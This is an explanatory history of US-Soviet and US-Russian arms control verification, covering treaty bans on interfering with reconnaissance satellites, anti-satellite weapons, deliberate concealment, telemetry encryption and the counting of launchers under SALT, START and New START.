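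A Soviet draft treaty of 1981 shows what a fuller definition might have looked like. It would have forbidden states to "destroy, damage, or disturb the normal functioning" of each other's spacecraft or to alter their flight paths. It would have protected any spacecraft that did not carry weapons, whether or not the owner used it for verification. The Office of Technology Assessment expected "disturb" to cause trouble, because the draft did not make clear whether the word covered jamming or action against a satellite's ground station. The word "interfere" in the 1972 clause is unclear in the same way.

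An accident can also stop a satellite from observing. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty therefore assigned the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a private US-Soviet body for discussing compliance, to consider "unintended interference". The 1976 treaty gave its own commission the same task. A 1971 agreement on avoiding accidental nuclear war also required the two governments to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications.

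None of this stopped either country from building a weapon to destroy satellites, or from testing it on a target of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment states that the SALT agreements did not restrict the development, testing or deployment of anti-satellite weapons, even those able to attack national technical means. A ban on the capability would have been very hard to write, because nuclear-armed missiles and missile-defence interceptors could also hit satellites in low orbits.

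Other treaties ruled out some designs. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear test explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The ABM Treaty banned space-based weapons that could also intercept strategic missiles. An interceptor launched from the ground or from an aircraft remained legal if it could not stop missiles.

### Soviet and American weapons

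The United States had tried first, in October 1959, when a missile launched from a B-47 bomber passed close to the American satellite Explorer VI. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the distance at under 20 miles. *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons* (Bateman, 2020) puts it at four nautical miles and says this was close enough for a weapon meant to carry a nuclear warhead.

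In May 1961 President Kennedy ordered an anti-satellite programme "at the earliest practicable time". Its main result was Program 437, which kept nuclear-tipped Thor missiles on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific from 1964. The missiles were difficult to aim at their targets. Gallagher and Steinbruner also point out in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space would damage American satellites as well as Soviet ones. The Air Force stopped maintaining the system in 1970 and formally decommissioned it in 1975.

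In 1968 the Soviet Union began testing a non-nuclear anti-satellite weapon that went into orbit and manoeuvred close to its target. American analysts considered it primitive and saw no immediate threat. The Nixon administration responded mildly, improving the protection of its own satellites but cutting research on non-nuclear anti-satellite weapons, because it expected these weapons to provoke the Soviets more than deter them.

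Soviet tests of the interceptor stopped in 1971. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner, Washington interpreted this as a sign that Moscow accepted mutual restraint, in keeping with the arms agreements then close to completion. Bateman offers another explanation, that the Soviet armed forces formally accepted the interceptor into service that year. They may have stopped testing simply because they had finished, so the pause is weak evidence about whether the coming treaty influenced the programme.

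In 1975, newspapers and officials faced the first serious allegation under the clause.

According to reports, the Soviet Union had used lasers to blind several American satellites temporarily. This would have breached the ban on interference if the satellites counted as national technical means. The Defense Department later concluded that a gas pipeline fire was the most likely cause. This is plausible, because a large gas fire can overload a heat-sensing satellite much as a laser can.

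The episode exposed a practical weakness in the ban. A satellite's owner knows at once when it has been blinded, but may need a long time to find out why. If the Defense Department had accepted the first explanation, the United States would have accused the Soviet Union of a serious violation because of an industrial accident.

The Soviet Union resumed its interceptor tests in 1976, when both countries had begun to doubt each other's commitment to détente. In the same year, the United States launched the first KH-11, a reconnaissance satellite that sent back digital images almost immediately. The new Soviet tests ran until 1978 and worried American officials much more than the earlier ones had. The tests did not break the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement, because the Soviet Union was not attacking American satellites.

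In January 1977, in the last days of his presidency, Gerald Ford signed National Security Decision Memorandum 345, which ordered a new anti-satellite weapon. According to Bateman, Ford wanted to be able to destroy the Soviet radar satellites that located NATO ships for attack. He also asked for "means for electronic nullification", meaning ways to disable a satellite without hitting it.

The choice of target shows how a government could plan for anti-satellite warfare while observing the ban. On the strict reading, the clause did not protect a satellite that guided missiles towards ships, because it was not verifying a treaty. The wide reading that both sides seem to have followed in peacetime would have protected it.

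### The talks of 1978–79

President Carter continued Ford's anti-satellite programme while proposing negotiations. In March 1977 he said he had suggested to the Soviets that both countries give up arming satellites and destroying observation satellites. The American weapon was the Miniature Homing Vehicle, a small interceptor launched from a fighter aircraft that would destroy a satellite by colliding with it. Some officials regarded the weapon as a bargaining chip, while others doubted that the United States should hold back now that the Soviet Union also had many military satellites.

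The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in January and February 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979. They discussed limits on using and developing anti-satellite weapons.

The second subject was very difficult because the two programmes were at different stages. The United States considered the Soviet interceptor operational but had not yet tested its own, potentially better, weapon. A short moratorium on tests in space would have suited Washington, which could have continued research on the ground while the Soviets stopped flight tests. A permanent ban might have left the Soviet Union with the only tested weapon.

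After the Vienna round, the delegations agreed that either side could notify the other when it was ready to resume, but neither did. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States did not ratify SALT II, and relations deteriorated. Neither government had formally withdrawn from the talks, but the 1972 clause remained the only specific protection for their reconnaissance satellites.

The Soviet Union returned to the subject with its 1981 draft treaty and a broader one in 1983. The 1983 draft would have banned all anti-satellite tests and required both countries to destroy the weapons they had, but it did not define an anti-satellite system. It would also have banned military uses of crewed spacecraft. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this ban conflicted with the existing verification clauses, because the United States used the Space Shuttle to launch its monitoring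 satellites.

The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either draft. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium on its tests in August 1983. In 1985 the United States used the Miniature Homing Vehicle to destroy one of its old weather satellites. The main legal restraint on American testing came from Congress, which had made funds for tests against objects in space conditional on a good-faith effort to negotiate limits.

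### Why neither side attacked

Gallagher and Steinbruner conclude that neither superpower used these weapons against the other's satellites, even at the height of tensions in the 1980s. Both had the means, so something besides inability must have held them back, although the weapons' limits helped. The Soviet interceptor could reach satellites at altitudes up to about 5,000 kilometres, and the most important American warning and communications satellites orbited far above that.

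One restraint was reciprocity, because each country had satellites that the other could attack or jam in return. The United States followed what Gallagher and Steinbruner call "contingent restraint", keeping its own efforts small as long as the Soviets did the same and letting them know it could speed up.

Reciprocity did not restrain both sides equally, however. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the United States depended more on its satellites, because its forces were spread around the world and it had fewer other ways to collect intelligence. The Soviet Union could replace lost satellites faster and could learn a great deal from America's open society. If the threat of losing satellites in return had been the only restraint, Moscow would have had more reason to attack than Washington.

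Fear of escalation probably also helped deter attacks on satellites. In 1972 Amrom Katz, who had worked on the early American reconnaissance programme, argued in a memorandum that the Soviets would not attack satellites because the consequences would be too grave. A country that suddenly lost its warning satellites might conclude that a missile attack was coming, so the attacker could not count on the response being confined to space.

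Both governments also needed to monitor each other's forces, as the Soviet wish to protect satellites in 1970 had shown. Each had a reason to allow this monitoring, because a rival that could not monitor its forces would have had to plan for the worst.

It is unclear from the record how much the clause added to these motives. The two countries had left each other's satellites alone for about a decade before 1972, and the same motives would have remained without a treaty. The clause did give each government a specific promise to invoke and, through the SCC, a private place to ask about suspicious events. It was never tested in a war between the two countries, when the temptation to attack satellites would have been greatest.

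### The legal position since New START expired

In his 2019 talk, Gleason predicted that when New START ended there would be no prohibition on interference "for the first time in 50 years". He and Riesbeck wrote in their 2020 paper that New START contained the only binding treaty ban on interference between the United States and Russia. Krepon, however, had also counted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty among the bans. Now that New START has ended, this disagreement affects whether any binding ban can be said to remain.

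Krepon is right about the text. Article II of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty bans interference with national technical means, and since neither party is known to have ended the treaty, the ban should still bind both. The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions contains a second ban. Both treaties entered into force in 1990, and under Article VIII of the 1976 treaty, neither party may terminate it while the threshold treaty remains in force.

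These surviving bans are much narrower than the one that expired. They protect sensors that a party uses to verify limits on underground explosions, such as seismic stations and satellites watching test sites. A satellite that photographs a test site on one orbit may photograph a missile field on the next, and its owner could argue that any interference hinders its monitoring of tests. Russia or the United States could reply that dazzling the satellite over a missile field has nothing to do with underground tests. No court or commission is known to have ruled on such an argument.

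Gleason was therefore wrong that no ban would remain, but he was right about the practical loss, since neither country now has a treaty promise that clearly protects its observation of the other's missiles, submarines and bombers. Protection is weakest for missile-warning satellites, which have little to do with underground testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* warns that intelligence analysts who find such a satellite blinded could now suspect an attack is under way.

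The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty would provide a wider ban on interference if it entered into force. For now, as Rusten notes, China, Russia and the United States have only a signatory's duty not to act against its object and purpose. Interference with test monitoring might violate that duty, but that argument is weaker than one based on a ban in force.

### General space law and China

The Outer Space Treaty still applies to all three countries. Article IX requires states to act in space with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties, and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. Gleason and Riesbeck report that many scholars think deliberate interference with another country's satellite would violate the duty of due regard. They add that a state planning such interference is unlikely to consult its target first, which would also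 breach the duty to consult.

This protection is weaker than the bilateral clause because a state can act against another's interests and still claim to have given them due regard. The treaty has no defined procedure for settling such a dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the article's wording too vague to be of much use for arms control.

The rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, are more specific. They prohibit harmful radio interference with satellite operations and provide a way to handle complaints. They help against jamming but do not mention national technical means, and they do not cover dazzling a satellite's camera with a laser, which does not involve radio.

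China has never been a party to the US-Soviet or US-Russian bans and, according to Breaking Defense, has never really acknowledged that they apply to it. Breaking Defense also quotes a US Defense Intelligence Agency finding that Chinese military writings listed reconnaissance and early-warning satellites among possible targets for attacks to "blind and deafen the enemy". These writings describe what China might do in a war and do not show that it would interfere in peacetime.

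The older restraint also had limits between the United States and Russia. By 2019, US agencies and outside researchers were reporting more Russian interference with GPS. Norway and Finland accused Russia of jamming GPS signals during a NATO exercise in November 2018, which Russia denied. Yet Breaking Defense reported that Russia and China had so far avoided jamming missile-warning satellites and others directly linked to nuclear operations. The restraint seems to have protected nuclear-monitoring satellites better than military satellites in general.

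### Proposals for a separate agreement

In every earlier agreement, the ban on interference was tied to limits on weapons or tests and ended when those limits did. Gleason and Riesbeck propose a separate agreement in which the United States and Russia would agree not to interfere with each other's national technical means, whether or not they could agree on warhead numbers. If the US Senate would not approve a treaty, the governments could use a non-binding memorandum.

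They also consider a wider agreement, made either by opening the bilateral one to other states or through a UN Security Council resolution. They suggest that either version might require governments to identify which satellites are national technical means. This would make violations easier to establish, but it would remove the ambiguity that had extended protection to nearly every military satellite. A satellite left off the list might look like a permitted target.

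Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, which first appeared in Foreign Affairs before New START's 2021 extension, proposes avoiding this choice by protecting all satellites. Its treaty would include China and cover both commercial and government satellites, but only in peacetime. New satellites would carry inexpensive sensors to detect interference, and an international body could compare their reports with actual failures and publish confirmed cases. Such a system might have helped in 1975, when the first task was to distinguish a laser from a fire.

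According to the article, Russia and China would probably object that the United States and its allies have much stronger commercial space industries and would therefore gain most. Russia and China also have their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which they would not want a new proposal to displace. The article suggests that the United States could begin with willing states and hope that the others join later. That might establish a useful norm, but at first it would bind the countries least likely to interfere with American satellites.

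In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment had discussed a more modest approach, "rules of the road" under which states would restrict provocative acts such as making unexplained close approaches to foreign satellites or shining low-power beams at them. Observers can often detect such acts without knowing what a satellite is for. The rules would also specify at least some acts that count as interference, which the treaties never did.

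Demand for a new agreement may grow because inspections look unlikely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes a plan for "cooperative technical means", under which states would use national or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track their bombers without sending inspectors. Interference with the satellites would damage such an agreement much more than it would have damaged New START, because states would have no inspections to fall back on.

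### Nuclear talks and weapons in orbit in 2026

Neither government has adopted any of these proposals. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's "central quantitative restrictions" for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. His offer covered the limits on missiles, bombers and warheads but did not mention the verification clause. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov made a pledge in February 2026 that also concerned the limits.

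The United States did not formally take up the offer before the treaty expired. On 6 February its representative told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that President Trump wanted a better agreement, and complained that New START did not account for China's growing arsenal. China had said the day before that it would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations for the time being. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff wrote in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that it was unclear whether Washington and Moscow had reached even an informal understanding about warheads. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said on 17 February that he knew of "no such agreement".

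Weapons in orbit have become a further obstacle. In his 2025 offer, Putin warned that American preparations to put missile-defence interceptors in space could nullify Russia's efforts to preserve the existing limits. A year later, the Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov said that American plans to deploy weapons in orbit endangered talks on a successor to New START (Fenin, *Атомный разрыв* ["Atomic Rift"], Izvestia, 2026).

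The ABM Treaty would have prohibited such interceptors if it had still been in force. An interceptor that can hit a missile in flight might also be able to hit a satellite. The two surviving test-ban clauses would not prevent either country from deploying one, and would apply only if a country used its interceptor against a protected sensor.

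## The ban on deliberate concealment

A ban on interfering with satellites would have achieved little if each country could cover its silos. So each side promised, in paragraph 3 of the 1972 verification clause, not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede the other's verification by national technical means. A second sentence limited the promise, which "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

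### What a government could still hide

This wording let both countries keep a great deal secret. Covering something broke the rule only if the government meant to conceal it and the other side needed to see it to check a limit in the agreement. Neither government had to publish anything. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, so either country could hide a warhead's design, a missile's accuracy or the number of missiles leaving a factory.

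A broader ban would have been very hard to negotiate. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), said at the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the Soviets saw secrecy as a national asset and wanted something in return from the United States for giving up any significant part of it.

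The exemption for existing practices suited the Americans too. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper for President Ford, Kissinger (1975) explained that the United States had overhauled submarines in covered facilities for years and did not have to stop. An unqualified ban might have forced both navies to work on submarines in the open.

The exemption covered only four kinds of work and did not mention testing, storing or deploying weapons. "Current" presumably meant the practices of May 1972, but the agreement did not list them. An analyst who noticed a roof over a shipyard in 1974 would have had to search old photographs to learn whether it was there in May 1972.

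*Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, argued that the exemption "virtually invites circumvention". Soviet shipyards had reportedly put canvas and planking over areas where they built and refitted missile submarines, and Moscow replied that this had been standard practice before SALT I. The study concluded that the Soviet Union had made the central provisions on verification practically worthless without directly violating them.

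That conclusion goes too far. A roof could hide the number of hulls under construction and so shorten the warning the United States would get. But a finished submarine had to leave the yard, and the replacement rules took effect when it began sea trials. American negotiators had also seen the risk of covers at a later stage, and on 20 May 1972 they declared unilaterally that the clause was particularly important for submarines being fitted out or berthed.

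### The American complaint of 1975

Soviet concealment connected with strategic weapons increased substantially during 1974, according to a State Department account printed with the Senate hearing. The United States raised the matter at a special session of the SCC in early 1975, and Ford reviewed it with his advisers on 5 March. Kissinger's paper listed the activities in the left-hand column below.

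| What American analysts saw | Difficulty in calling it a violation |
|---|---|
| Canvas and netting over equipment, launch pads and revetments (protective walls) at the Plesetsk and Kapustin Yar test sites | Moscow said the Interim Agreement did not cover such activity at test ranges |
| Shed-like covers over rail spurs at a missile factory | The agreement did not limit missile production |
| Covers over submarine hull sections at a shipyard | Existing construction practices were exempt |
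| Covers over a missile storage area at an ABM test range | The ABM Treaty limited launchers at test ranges, not missiles in storage |
| Dummy submarines | A dummy hides nothing, and would make the Soviet total look larger |

Kissinger described the sheds at the factory as "clearly intended to deny photographic coverage". But proof of intent was not enough to establish a violation, because the Soviet Union could build as many missiles as it liked.

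The minutes of the meeting (National Security Council, 1975) show that the advisers faced the same problem with the nets. Ford asked whether a cover was itself a violation. William Colby, the director of the CIA, said it was only an ambiguity, since the Soviets had not agreed to refrain from developing mobile missiles. His colleague Carl Duckett pointed out that similar nets had been in place before SALT I, so Moscow could argue that it was not changing its practices. That argument was weak for nets over test equipment, because the exemption did not mention testing.

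When the Soviets removed one net, analysts found only a revetment, because whatever had been under the net could be moved. Kissinger said that deploying missiles under netting would certainly be a violation, but Graybeal answered that there was no evidence of this and that all the nets had been at test ranges. The group also looked at a photograph of a rubber submarine with a bend in it. Kissinger said he did not know what it violated, and Colby attributed it to the Soviet liking for secrecy.

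The Soviet replies in the SCC were mixed. In at least one case the Soviets said they could not find the activity the Americans objected to, but intelligence from the time suggested that they might already have cut back on concealment. The State Department's account says that by early 1975 the concealment no longer seemed to be expanding, and that none of it had prevented the United States from verifying compliance.

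The Heritage Foundation asked whether "no longer expanding" meant that the existing concealment was continuing. It probably did, but the clause prohibited only concealment that impeded verification, and the United States had just said that this concealment did not. American officials had instead been complaining about a trend that might impede verification later, which the clause did not cover. They may still have persuaded Moscow to stop adding covers, though the timing does not prove it.

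The United States had a stronger case in early 1977, when analysts saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. American officials could now name the limit that the net kept satellites from checking, an agreed statement that neither side would significantly enlarge its silos. The Soviet Union maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the work, but later removed the net. The Heritage Foundation suspected that the Soviets removed it only because they had finished the tests they wanted to hide, and the public record does not rule this out.

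### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet Union had its own complaint about the shelters that American crews placed over silos for Minuteman, the main American ICBM. From 1962 to 1972 the United States used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to protect the work from the weather. In 1973 it began strengthening and modernising the silos under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve were in place at any time, and each stayed up for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

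Moscow said that the shelters could amount to deliberate concealment and should be removed. Washington replied that it used them only for environmental protection. This was probably true, but a satellite photograph could not show why a shelter was there. The shelters also blocked the satellites' view while crews were altering silos whose dimensions the agreement restricted. It was unclear whether the exemption for existing practices protected the Americans, because the large shelters were a new form of an old practice.

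Graybeal considered this the only legitimate complaint the Soviets had raised. In early 1975 the American side offered to change how it used the shelters as part of arrangements to settle other ambiguities. Graybeal told the Senate that linking separate compliance issues in this way was generally a mistake.

The two governments narrowed the dispute in stages. In early 1977 they confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification, and the United States reduced the size of its shelters by almost half. Without that reduction, Washington would have found it awkward to object to the Soviet net over the test silo that year. The Soviets replied that the smaller shelters still hindered their satellites.

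In November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations, the Soviets complained more specifically that they had trouble telling Minuteman II silos from Minuteman III silos, and that the shelters made this worse. The difference mattered because Minuteman II carried one warhead and Minuteman III carried several, and the new treaty would set a separate limit on launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, a month before the signing, while insisting that it had always complied.

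The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) repeated the 1972 paragraph on concealment and added several explanations. One common understanding prohibited shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification. This understanding omitted the word "deliberate", so the ban applied whatever a government's reason for putting up the shelter.

SALT II also ended the argument about test ranges by stating expressly that the ban on concealment covered testing, including attempts to hide which missile went with which launcher. The two sides agreed that they could still test penetration aids, such as decoys, which a missile carries to confuse defences. The treaty also gave the SCC the task of considering "unintended impeding" of verification, a description that fits the American account of the Minuteman shelters very well.

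The general definition described deliberate concealment measures as measures a state carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification, which added little to the original phrase. The specific rule on shelters was much easier to apply. Both sides knew where the silos were and that satellites had to be able to see them, so either could object to a particular shelter without revealing anything secret about its own cameras.

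New START later exempted environmental shelters and covering practices at ICBM bases from the ban. A ban on shelters presumably mattered less once inspectors could visit the bases.

### What telemetry reveals

A missile's telemetry includes readings of acceleration, fuel flow and engine pressure. Its engineers need these readings because a test may leave little wreckage to examine. Foreign analysts who intercept the signal can reconstruct much of what the engineers learned if they can work out which stream of numbers represents which measurement.

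The most valuable result for arms control was the missile's weight. High above the atmosphere, where there is almost no drag, the acceleration that an onboard instrument registers equals the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass. Analysts can estimate the thrust from fuel flow and engine pressure, and then calculate

mass = thrust ÷ measured acceleration.

Suppose the last stage produces 300,000 newtons of thrust and the instrument reads 60 metres per second squared just before the fuel runs out. The remaining mass is then 5,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 2,000 kilograms, the other 3,000 are the throw-weight, which consists of the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, the mechanism that releases these vehicles and any penetration aids. Small changes in motion can also show when the mechanism releases each vehicle.

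The SS-20, a Soviet mobile intermediate-range missile, is a disputed example. The Heritage Foundation, citing an article by the former defence secretary Melvin Laird, reported that American analysts had decoded the missile's telemetry and believed that it carried about 2,000 pounds of ballast in tests. If the Soviets replaced this weight with fuel, the missile could reach intercontinental range, which would make it a strategic weapon. Graybeal thought Laird's article stretched the facts considerably, and the State Department said there was no evidence that the Soviets had modified the SS-20 to extend its range. Whether or not the ballast was real, the case shows why analysts wanted telemetry, since a photograph would not have revealed what was inside the missile.

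A state can deny this information by encrypting the readings before the missile transmits them. Foreign stations can still pick up the signal and detect the test, but they cannot recover the measurements. Radars can still follow the missile's path and track the objects that come down. Encryption therefore hinders estimates of weight and engine performance more than it hinders detection of the test.

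### The encryption rule in SALT II

Critics accused the Soviet Union of violating the Interim Agreement by encrypting telemetry. The State Department answered that encryption would violate the agreement if it impeded verification, but that the United States did not consider it to have done so. The State Department had the better reading, because the agreement limited launchers and silo dimensions, which satellites could photograph, and did not limit how much a missile could carry.

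SALT II did contain such limits. Article IV of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* barred ICBMs with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest already deployed. It allowed each side only one new type of light ICBM, and neither side could test an existing type with more re-entry vehicles than before. The new ICBM could carry at most ten re-entry vehicles, and a submarine missile at most fourteen.

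To tell a new type of missile from an improved old one, the negotiators set a tolerance of 5 percent on several measurements, including launch-weight and throw-weight. Analysts would find it very hard to detect such a small difference without good test data. Encryption that was lawful under the Interim Agreement could therefore violate SALT II, although the main text on concealment had not changed.

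The negotiators dealt with encryption in another common understanding. Each side could transmit telemetry however it liked, "including its encryption", but neither could deliberately deny telemetric information when this impeded verification. This compromise let a state protect readings that had nothing to do with the treaty as long as it left the relevant ones open. A complete ban on encryption would have exposed matters that the treaty did not limit, such as a missile's reliability.

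The understanding did not say which readings were relevant, so to prove a breach, the United States would have had to explain why it needed a particular measurement and why it could not get the same information another way. Doing so would have revealed to Moscow which signals American stations could receive and how well analysts understood them. Soviet engineers could have used that knowledge to hide other information more effectively.

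The Soviet Union would have faced the opposite problem if it wanted to comply. Its engineers knew what every channel contained, but they did not know what the Americans could work out from radar or the unencrypted channels. They might have impeded verification by encrypting a reading they thought the Americans did not need. The United States would have had the same problem with its own tests.

Graybeal had expected this and still favoured the vague wording. He told the Senate that discussions of telemetry would be among the most sensitive and dangerous the SCC would face, and warned of a "slippery slope" towards revealing what the United States knew and needed. He thought a precise list of protected channels would have exposed intelligence sources and made Soviet conduct harder to challenge, and that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating.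 Kissinger had similarly written to Ford in 1975 that too many detailed rules would encourage each side to work around them.

The vague wording made complaints easier to raise, because the United States could object to any worrying pattern of encryption, but it also made them harder to settle. The Soviet Union could reply that the encrypted data had nothing to do with the treaty, and the United States could not easily refute this without revealing the information it was trying to protect. A government that wanted to keep encrypting could therefore do so with little risk that anyone would prove a violation.

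The Senate Intelligence Committee predicted that under SALT II the Soviet Union would probably continue nearly all its concealment and deception practices and might try new ones. The committee still considered the SCC valuable for resolving disputes.

The treaty never entered into force, but both governments said they would observe it. In January 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule on encryption. By then the two sides would have found it hard to work out what the rule meant. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the SCC's role was "heavily downplayed" between 1981 and 1985, and that public allegations of cheating further limited useful discussion there.

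### Telemetry in START I and New START

START I, signed in 1991, removed the need to decide which measurements mattered. Each side had to broadcast the measurements from its missile tests and could not encrypt them, jam the signal or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. The treaty exempted a limited number of tests. After all other tests, the testing side also had to hand over recordings of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret them.

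This made violations much easier to recognise. If a missile sent a scrambled signal during a non-exempt test, the other side could object without showing what the signal contained or why it mattered. The objecting side also did not have to reveal how well its own stations had recorded the flight, because it was entitled to the recordings anyway. As with the shelters over silos, the ban on concealment worked better once both sides knew what ought to be visible.

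The drawback was that each side gave away test data that had nothing to do with the treaty. Both accepted this partly because START I depended heavily on flight-test results. It limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles and counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. A state could have undermined these rules by secretly testing a missile with a larger payload or more warheads.

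New START had no limit on throw-weight, and its inspectors checked how many warheads a selected missile actually carried. Telemetry was therefore no longer essential to verification, and the treaty contained no general ban on encrypting it. The two sides exchanged telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and each chose which of its own launches to include. Equal numbers mattered to Russia because it was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so a full exchange would have taught the Americans more than the Russians.

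The parties had to agree to the telemetry exchange each year, and it ended after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. In June 2023 the United States responded by withholding telemetry from its own missile launches.

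## Counting launchers, missile types and warheads

Under the SALT agreements, it was mainly launchers that had to stay visible, although the danger came from the warheads. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, criticized this focus in *Reflections: The SALT Process*, a 1979 article for *The New Yorker*. He described a land-based launcher as a hole in the ground. "You could get hurt by falling into one," he wrote, but warheads killed people.

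According to Moynihan, American planners assumed that an attacker had to aim two warheads at a silo to be reasonably sure of destroying it. An attack on all 1,054 American ICBM launchers would therefore have taken 2,108 warheads. With one warhead per missile, the Soviet Union would have needed 2,108 missiles, far more than the 1,398 ICBM launchers it had in 1978. With ten per missile, it would have needed 211, and fitting the extra warheads would not have changed the count of launchers. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, also thinks that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs and heavy payloads would have been enough to threaten the Minuteman force.

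### Why the negotiators chose launchers

A missile silo was large, stayed in one place, took a long time to build and had no other use. Satellites could photograph it repeatedly, and analysts could compare the pictures. A warhead sat under a missile's nose cone, where satellites could not photograph it.

Even critics of SALT accepted that launchers were easy to count. Moynihan wrote that each side could effectively count the other's silos, submarines and bombers. Paul Bennett, who defended SALT II in the press, observed that critics mostly skipped the subject because satellites counted launchers so well. He also said American cameras could show details as small as a golf ball, which was probably an exaggeration. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University, put the limit at six inches to a foot from 100 miles away, still much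 sharper than anyone needed to find a silo.

The negotiators could have tried to limit missiles instead, but factories built those indoors, where satellites could not see them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the signing, criticizes the Soviets for wanting to limit production and deployment while refusing the on-site inspections needed to verify such limits.

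Counting launchers left spare missiles out of the total. SALT II tried to make spares less useful by banning rapid-reload systems and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reports a critic's charge that the Soviet Union had practised reloading as many as forty silos for the SS-18, its largest ICBM, during an exercise. The exercise lasted five days, so it was weak evidence of a rapid-reload system, but it did suggest that the Soviet Union had more missiles than silos, which the treaty allowed.

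The negotiators also had to settle when a weapon began to count, and they chose moments that a satellite could observe. Under the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a bomber counted once it left the building where its assembly was finished. A silo being converted for a MIRVed missile counted as soon as the work definitely showed that purpose. Weapons in storage continued to count until their owner dismantled them under agreed procedures. A special clause exempted 177 derelict, partly dismantled American launchers for the old Atlas and Titan I missiles.

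### The odds of missing a silo

The following numbers are an illustration and not historical data. Suppose that crews take 18 months to build a silo, that a satellite passes over once a month, and that each pass has a 30 percent chance of a clear view. The chance of missing the silo on any one pass is 0.7, and the chance of missing it on all 18 is

0.7^18 ≈ 0.0016, or about 0.16 percent.

The satellite also has an 88 percent chance of a clear view of the silo within the first six months, which would give the other side a year's warning before the silo was ready.

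The formula assumes that every pass has the same odds and that the weather is independent from one pass to the next. It also assumes that the work stays visible throughout and that analysts recognise a silo whenever they have a clear picture of one. The result changes substantially if any of these assumptions fails.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Chance of missing the silo |
|---|---|---|
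| No change | 0.7^18 | 0.16% |
| Cloud hides the site for six winter months | 0.7^12 | 1.4% |
| Analysts recognise the silo in only half of the clear pictures | 0.85^18 | 5.4% |
| The work is visible for only six months | 0.7^6 | 12% |

A government would gain little from one hidden silo and would need dozens to change the strategic balance. Each additional silo would give satellites another chance to detect the buildup, though clouds would often hide silos in the same field at the same time.

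Milburn and Watman made a similar calculation for a secret programme to build a new weapon. They divided the programme into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and assumed that the United States had no chance of detecting the research and an even chance of detecting each later stage. The probability of missing all four later stages is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. They called this a worst case, but the calculation also assumes that the chance of detecting each stage is independent of the others, and a government skilled at hiding one stage might be skilled at hiding the rest.

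They were less confident about detecting extra missiles of an existing type, and acknowledged that the Soviet Union might secretly deploy 100, about 4 percent of the total that SALT II permitted. This did not trouble them much, because they thought verification was adequate if it made timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation.

### The SALT II ceilings

SALT II set one overall ceiling and three lower ones within it. The table compares these ceilings with data for 1 November 1978, which the two governments agreed on and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The totals are sums of the launchers and bombers in those data.

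| What counted | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 576 |

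The Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers to reach 2,250, and the United States 34. Both could still have added MIRVed missiles, and the Soviet Union could have added up to 244 more launchers of MIRVed ICBMs.

President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the ceilings of 2,400 and 1,320 at Vladivostok in 1974. President Carter later negotiated the ceiling of 1,200. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in September 1977 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered him 1,250. Carter held out for 1,200 because, under the 1,320 ceiling, that left room for 120 bombers with cruise missiles, a weapon in which the United States was ahead. He regarded this as compensation for the 308 heavy missiles that only the Soviet Union was allowed to have.

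The US government's official account of the treaty, in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, states that the United States did not rely on the exchanged data for verification. The exchange was still useful because, if the two governments applied a counting rule differently, their totals would disagree, and they could discover this before either accused the other of cheating.

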